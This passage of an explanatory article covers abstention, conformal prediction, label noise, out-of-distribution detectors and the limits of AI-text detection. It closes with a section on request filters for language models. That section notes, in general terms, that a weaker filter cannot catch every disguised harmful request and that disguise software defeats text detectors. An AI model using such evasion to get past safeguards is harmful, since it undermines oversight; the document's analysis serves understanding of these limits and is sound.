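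Abstaining protects only against uncertainty that the classifier's probabilities reflect, so no threshold would help if the relationship between inputs and classes changed. If a new dye made half of the clear orange readings come from blue items, the machine would still assign those readings a 99% probability of orange. It would get 200 of 400 wrong without abstaining.

For cases where the costs of errors are also unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes limiting how often the classifier may abstain instead of assigning a cost to each error. This suits a clinic that can review 50 scans a day, because that limit doesn't depend on error costs.

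### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Instead of abstaining completely, a classifier can name every class that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets so that they contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any trained classifier and needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labeled items that the classifier did not train on:

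1. Give each calibration item a score that is high when its label looks implausible, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave that label.
2. For 90% coverage and n items, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score is at or below the cutoff.

With the 1,000 items from the conveyor belt as the calibration set, 792 items score 0.01 because they have a clear reading and the expected colour. The 120 orange items with grey readings score 0.4, the 80 blue ones score 0.6, and the other 8 items score 0.99. The cutoff for 90% coverage is the 901st lowest score, which is 0.4. A grey item's set then contains only orange, because blue's score of 0.6 is above the cutoff. The sets contain the true class for 912 of the 1,000 items, which meets the 90% target.

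A grey item whose set is "orange" has only a 60% chance of being orange, despite the 90% guarantee. The guarantee is an average over all possible draws of calibration and test items, so it doesn't apply to a particular input or kind of input. Here the sets cover 99% of orange items but only 82.5% of blue ones. If the factory asks for 95% coverage, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and every grey item gets the set "orange or blue", which is the same as abstaining on grey items.

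The guarantee also requires new items to come from the same distribution as the calibration items. When oranges fall to 20% of the stream, the 90% sets cover only 85.8% of items.

### Calibrating with wrong labels

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested what happens when some calibration labels are wrong. Using the CIFAR-10H votes, they calibrated on one annotator's label for each image, which differed from the majority label on about 5% of images. They then checked whether the prediction sets contained the majority label. The sets covered the intended 90% of test images when calibrated on majority labels, and about 93% when calibrated on the single annotator's labels.

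Coverage rose because a randomly wrong label usually looks implausible, so it gets a high score and pushes up the cutoff. If a clerk flips 5% of the labels on the conveyor belt at random, the cutoff for 90% coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and coverage of the true classes rises from 91.2% to 99.2%. The sets also get larger because every grey item now gets both colours, so someone has to sort 200 more items than the 90% target required.

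The result fails when wrong labels look plausible. In the earlier example, the clerk labels every grey item "orange" without looking. The cutoff for 95% coverage is now 0.4, and each grey item's set contains only orange. The sets contain 99.2% of the recorded labels but only 91.2% of the true classes, which is below the 95% target.

Einbinder and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels. Random flips raised coverage from 90% to about 94% for a classifier that knew the probabilities of the noisy labels, but coverage fell below 90% when the wrong labels moved items from the rarest classes to the most common one. They note that such noise is not unusual in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormal case as normal. They also prove that, for any label noise, some way of scoring classes lowers coverage.

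They suggest aiming for higher coverage to compensate. For example, if noise can change the distribution of labels by at most 5 percentage points, aiming for 95% ensures at least 90%. (The formula as printed has the wrong sign and would lower the target.) They concede that this may not be very useful, since the size of the change is hard to estimate. They conclude that users should feel safe with noisy labels in most cases. That seems reasonable for careless slips, but a team whose annotators tend to make the same mistakes should first check a sample of labels.

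### Estimating who is likely to be misjudged

A hospital may know that 5% of its training labels are wrong without knowing which ones. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how this affects individual patients. They call a prediction regretful if it matches the recorded label but is wrong, or differs from the recorded label but is right. With two classes, this happens exactly when the recorded label is wrong. The expected share of regretful predictions therefore equals the share of wrong labels, and no training method can reduce it. The hospital can only correct labels or make fewer predictions.

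The researchers demonstrated this on five clinical datasets by treating the existing labels as true and flipping some of the positive ones. One dataset recorded whether 20,334 patients died. After they flipped 40% of its positive labels, ordinary training gave a true error rate of 33.2%, and a method that allows for label noise reduced this to 19.4%. But 19.5% of predictions were regretful with both methods, and any of the 69.5% of patients with a negative label could have been affected. With only 5% of positive labels flipped, more than half the patients in every dataset could still have been affected, although only 2% to 3% of labels were wrong.

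The paper also reports that in a lung cancer dataset, up to 23.4% of predictions looked right but were wrong. That can't be a share of all predictions, since only 19.7% were regretful in either direction.

To estimate which predictions are likely to be mistakes, Nagaraj and colleagues retrain the model on many versions of the labels. They assume how often each class is mislabeled, then flip the recorded labels at random to match that assumption. They discard any version in which the share of flips is more than 10% away from what they expect, and train a new model on each remaining version. A person's score is the share of these versions in which the model's prediction differs from the person's label in that version.

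The researchers used these scores to decide when a model should abstain on a dataset of 15,254 patients, with 20% of the positive labels flipped. When the model abstained on 40% of patients, its error rate on the rest was 6.6% lower than when it abstained according to its own confidence. In a second test, on 992 experiments to find stretches of DNA that regulate genes, they measured how much models trained on different versions disagreed. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement raised the success rate by 10.7% compared with using confidence to choose which to skip.

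The patient comparison wasn't quite fair, because the new score used an easily obtained but unreliable label for each test patient and the confidence score didn't. The clinical noise was also simulated, and the method relied on information about how it was generated. A hospital would have to estimate how often its labels are wrong and in which direction.

Even a correct noise rate can give poor scores if it ignores the input. For example, when the clerk flips 5% of the labels at random, an item with a clear orange reading may be labeled "blue". If the noise rate depends only on the class, the label stays "blue" in about 95% of versions, while the retrained machine predicts "orange". The item's score is therefore about 95%, but the chance that "orange" is wrong is only 16%, because the label was probably flipped. The scores are better for choosing whom to recheck than for telling patients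 their chance of a mistake.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

So far every item has been orange or blue. If a green item arrives, the machine will still divide 100% of the probability between orange and blue, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch such items by scoring how unlike the training data each input is. The system then sets aside inputs with high scores.

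In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how well 20 such detectors work when the classifier has learned from unreliable labels. They trained 396 image classifiers, some on clean labels, some on labels with real human mistakes and some on labels with artificial mistakes. They mixed each classifier's usual test images with images from seven other sources, such as satellite photographs and pictures of food.

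The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. When about 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, the median AUROC dropped by over 5%. Mistakes spread evenly over all images usually did more harm than the same number of real human mistakes, probably because real mistakes cluster on certain images and the classifier can learn to make less confident predictions on those.

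Another test compared unfamiliar images with only those familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The most common detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, had a median AUROC of about 50%. Only four of the 20 detectors reached 60%. Most of the detectors therefore can't reliably tell a new kind of object from a familiar one that the classifier gets wrong. The four best all measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, but two did poorly with some network designs.

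This confusion does little harm if a person reviews everything the detector flags. It does harm if the system chooses the remedy automatically, because a grey item needs a second sensor and a green one needs a third bin. The researchers found the same weakness in networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested on detecting unfamiliar bird species or aircraft models. Anyone choosing a detector should ask for its results on misclassified familiar inputs as well as its overall AUROC.

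### How much evidence is in one text?

Telling AI-written text from human text shows what more evidence can do. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance, used earlier to compare old and new sensor readings and here to compare human and AI text. It is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

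The limit holds because the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the detector becomes less strict, and the formula gives the largest possible area under that curve.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is 0.1, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 11% of AI texts. If half the texts came from AI, even the best detector would misclassify 45% of all the texts.

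Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as language models imitate people better. They found that the estimated TV distance fell as models grew, but they measured this on GPT-2 and small artificial examples, and they say that TV is extremely difficult to estimate for real text. The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit but reply that it applies to a single text. With more independent texts from the same source, the distance between the distributions of human and AI collections grows towards 1, unless the human and AI distributions are identical. They calculate that the number of texts needed to tell the sources apart grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text.

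Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, and nothing else differs, so TV is 0.1. A guess based on one text is right 55% of the time. Classifying an account by how many of its posts contain the phrase is right about 84% of the time with 100 posts and 95% with about 270. If the gap were half as wide, the same accuracy would take about four times as many posts. Some differences with the same TV take far fewer posts to detect. If the phrase appeared in 10% of AI texts and no human ones, 29 AI posts would have a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

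In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts instead of one. A second independent text would usually raise the AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, so something else about the pairs probably helped. The paper's theory also accounts for related texts. Ten posts on one topic contain less independent evidence than ten on different topics, so a detector needs more posts when they share a topic.

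The reply works well for an account that may be a bot with thousands of posts. It is less useful to a teacher with only one essay. It is also less useful when an author writes some texts and generates others, because the calculation assumes that every text has the same kind of source. Longer texts also help. Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors did reasonably well on medium and long passages but were less accurate on those under 50 words.

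### What detectors could and could not do in 2026

By late 2026, ordinary AI text was easy to detect. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading language models to judge 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The commercial detector Pangram did about equally well, though one of the paper's authors works for the company that sells it. A detector's catch rate minus its false alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two classes, so the TV between fully AI-written and human text here must be about 0.97 or more.

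How much AI text differs from human writing depends on how someone uses the AI. Epoch AI tested three detectors on human writing, on AI text from a prompt of a few words, and on AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors caught nearly all the texts from simple prompts but missed imitations far more often, especially in scientific writing. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, so some of the missed texts had still raised suspicion.

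Editing causes a different problem. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts and had a language model either rewrite each abstract or write a new one from the article. These are the results for the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before such tools were in common use:

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
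|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after software to disguise them | 1.5% | 4% |

Pangram flagged 80% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 49%. Karr and colleagues treat the rewrites as a stand-in for permitted editing, but their prompt went beyond a grammar check by asking for better and more human-sounding prose.

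Suppose a university allows students to polish their own work with AI but not to have AI write it, and equal numbers of students do each. At Pangram's rates for the older abstracts, about 40% of the flagged texts would come from students who had followed the rules. Polished and generated texts can both contain a model's wording, and a detector of that wording doesn't measure who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge the source of the ideas separately, and the best one was right about 97% of the time on a sample of 860 documents. But a student who supplied the argument and a student who asked the AI for one could still submit the same text.

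Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. These contain evidence that the finished text lacks, so they help with an essay in the same way that the second sensor helps with a grey item.

### Identical requests with different purposes

The same limit applies to a filter that decides which requests a language model should answer. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask, in the same words, how a known computer virus spreads. The danger depends on what the sender will do with the answer, which isn't in the text. A filter that receives only the text can't treat the two senders differently, except by chance.

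Suppose 1,000 people send this request, and 10 of them intend harm. The filter can either allow all the requests or refuse them all. A larger filter or more training examples would at best show that 1% of senders are dangerous. Refusing is better only if answering one malicious sender does more than 99 times as much harm as answering one legitimate user does good. That depends on the subject and on whether the malicious sender could easily find the answer elsewhere. A partial answer that explains the principle but leaves out operational detail can reduce the harm, though it may also be less useful to legitimate users.

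Theoretical results on filtering extend the problem to harmful and harmless requests whose text differs. Broadly, they show that a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't recognise every harmful request, because some can be disguised. They don't show how common these failures are in practice.

More evidence about the sender can separate requests that can't be told apart by their text. An account's earlier requests may help, just as having several posts by one author does. Under verified access, the provider checks who a person is and why they need the answer before giving it. Suppose 990 legitimate users and 10 criminals send the same request. If four in five legitimate users complete the check and one in ten criminals gets past it, the model answers 792 legitimate users and one criminal.

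The other 198 legitimate users get no answer. They may be students or independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them, or people who can't safely give their names. The provider has to pay for the checks and protect the personal data it collects. A check is also better at establishing who someone is than what they intend, so it won't stop a qualified person who means harm or someone using a stolen account. An approved user can also pass the answer on.

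A benchmark that gives each request a single label, "harmful" or "harmless", can't measure how well a system handles such cases. If the test labels the virus question "harmful", a filter that refuses it gets full marks, even though 990 of the 1,000 people who sent it had a good reason to ask. A fairer test would include information about the sender and report the share of legitimate users who get an answer and the share of dangerous users who do.
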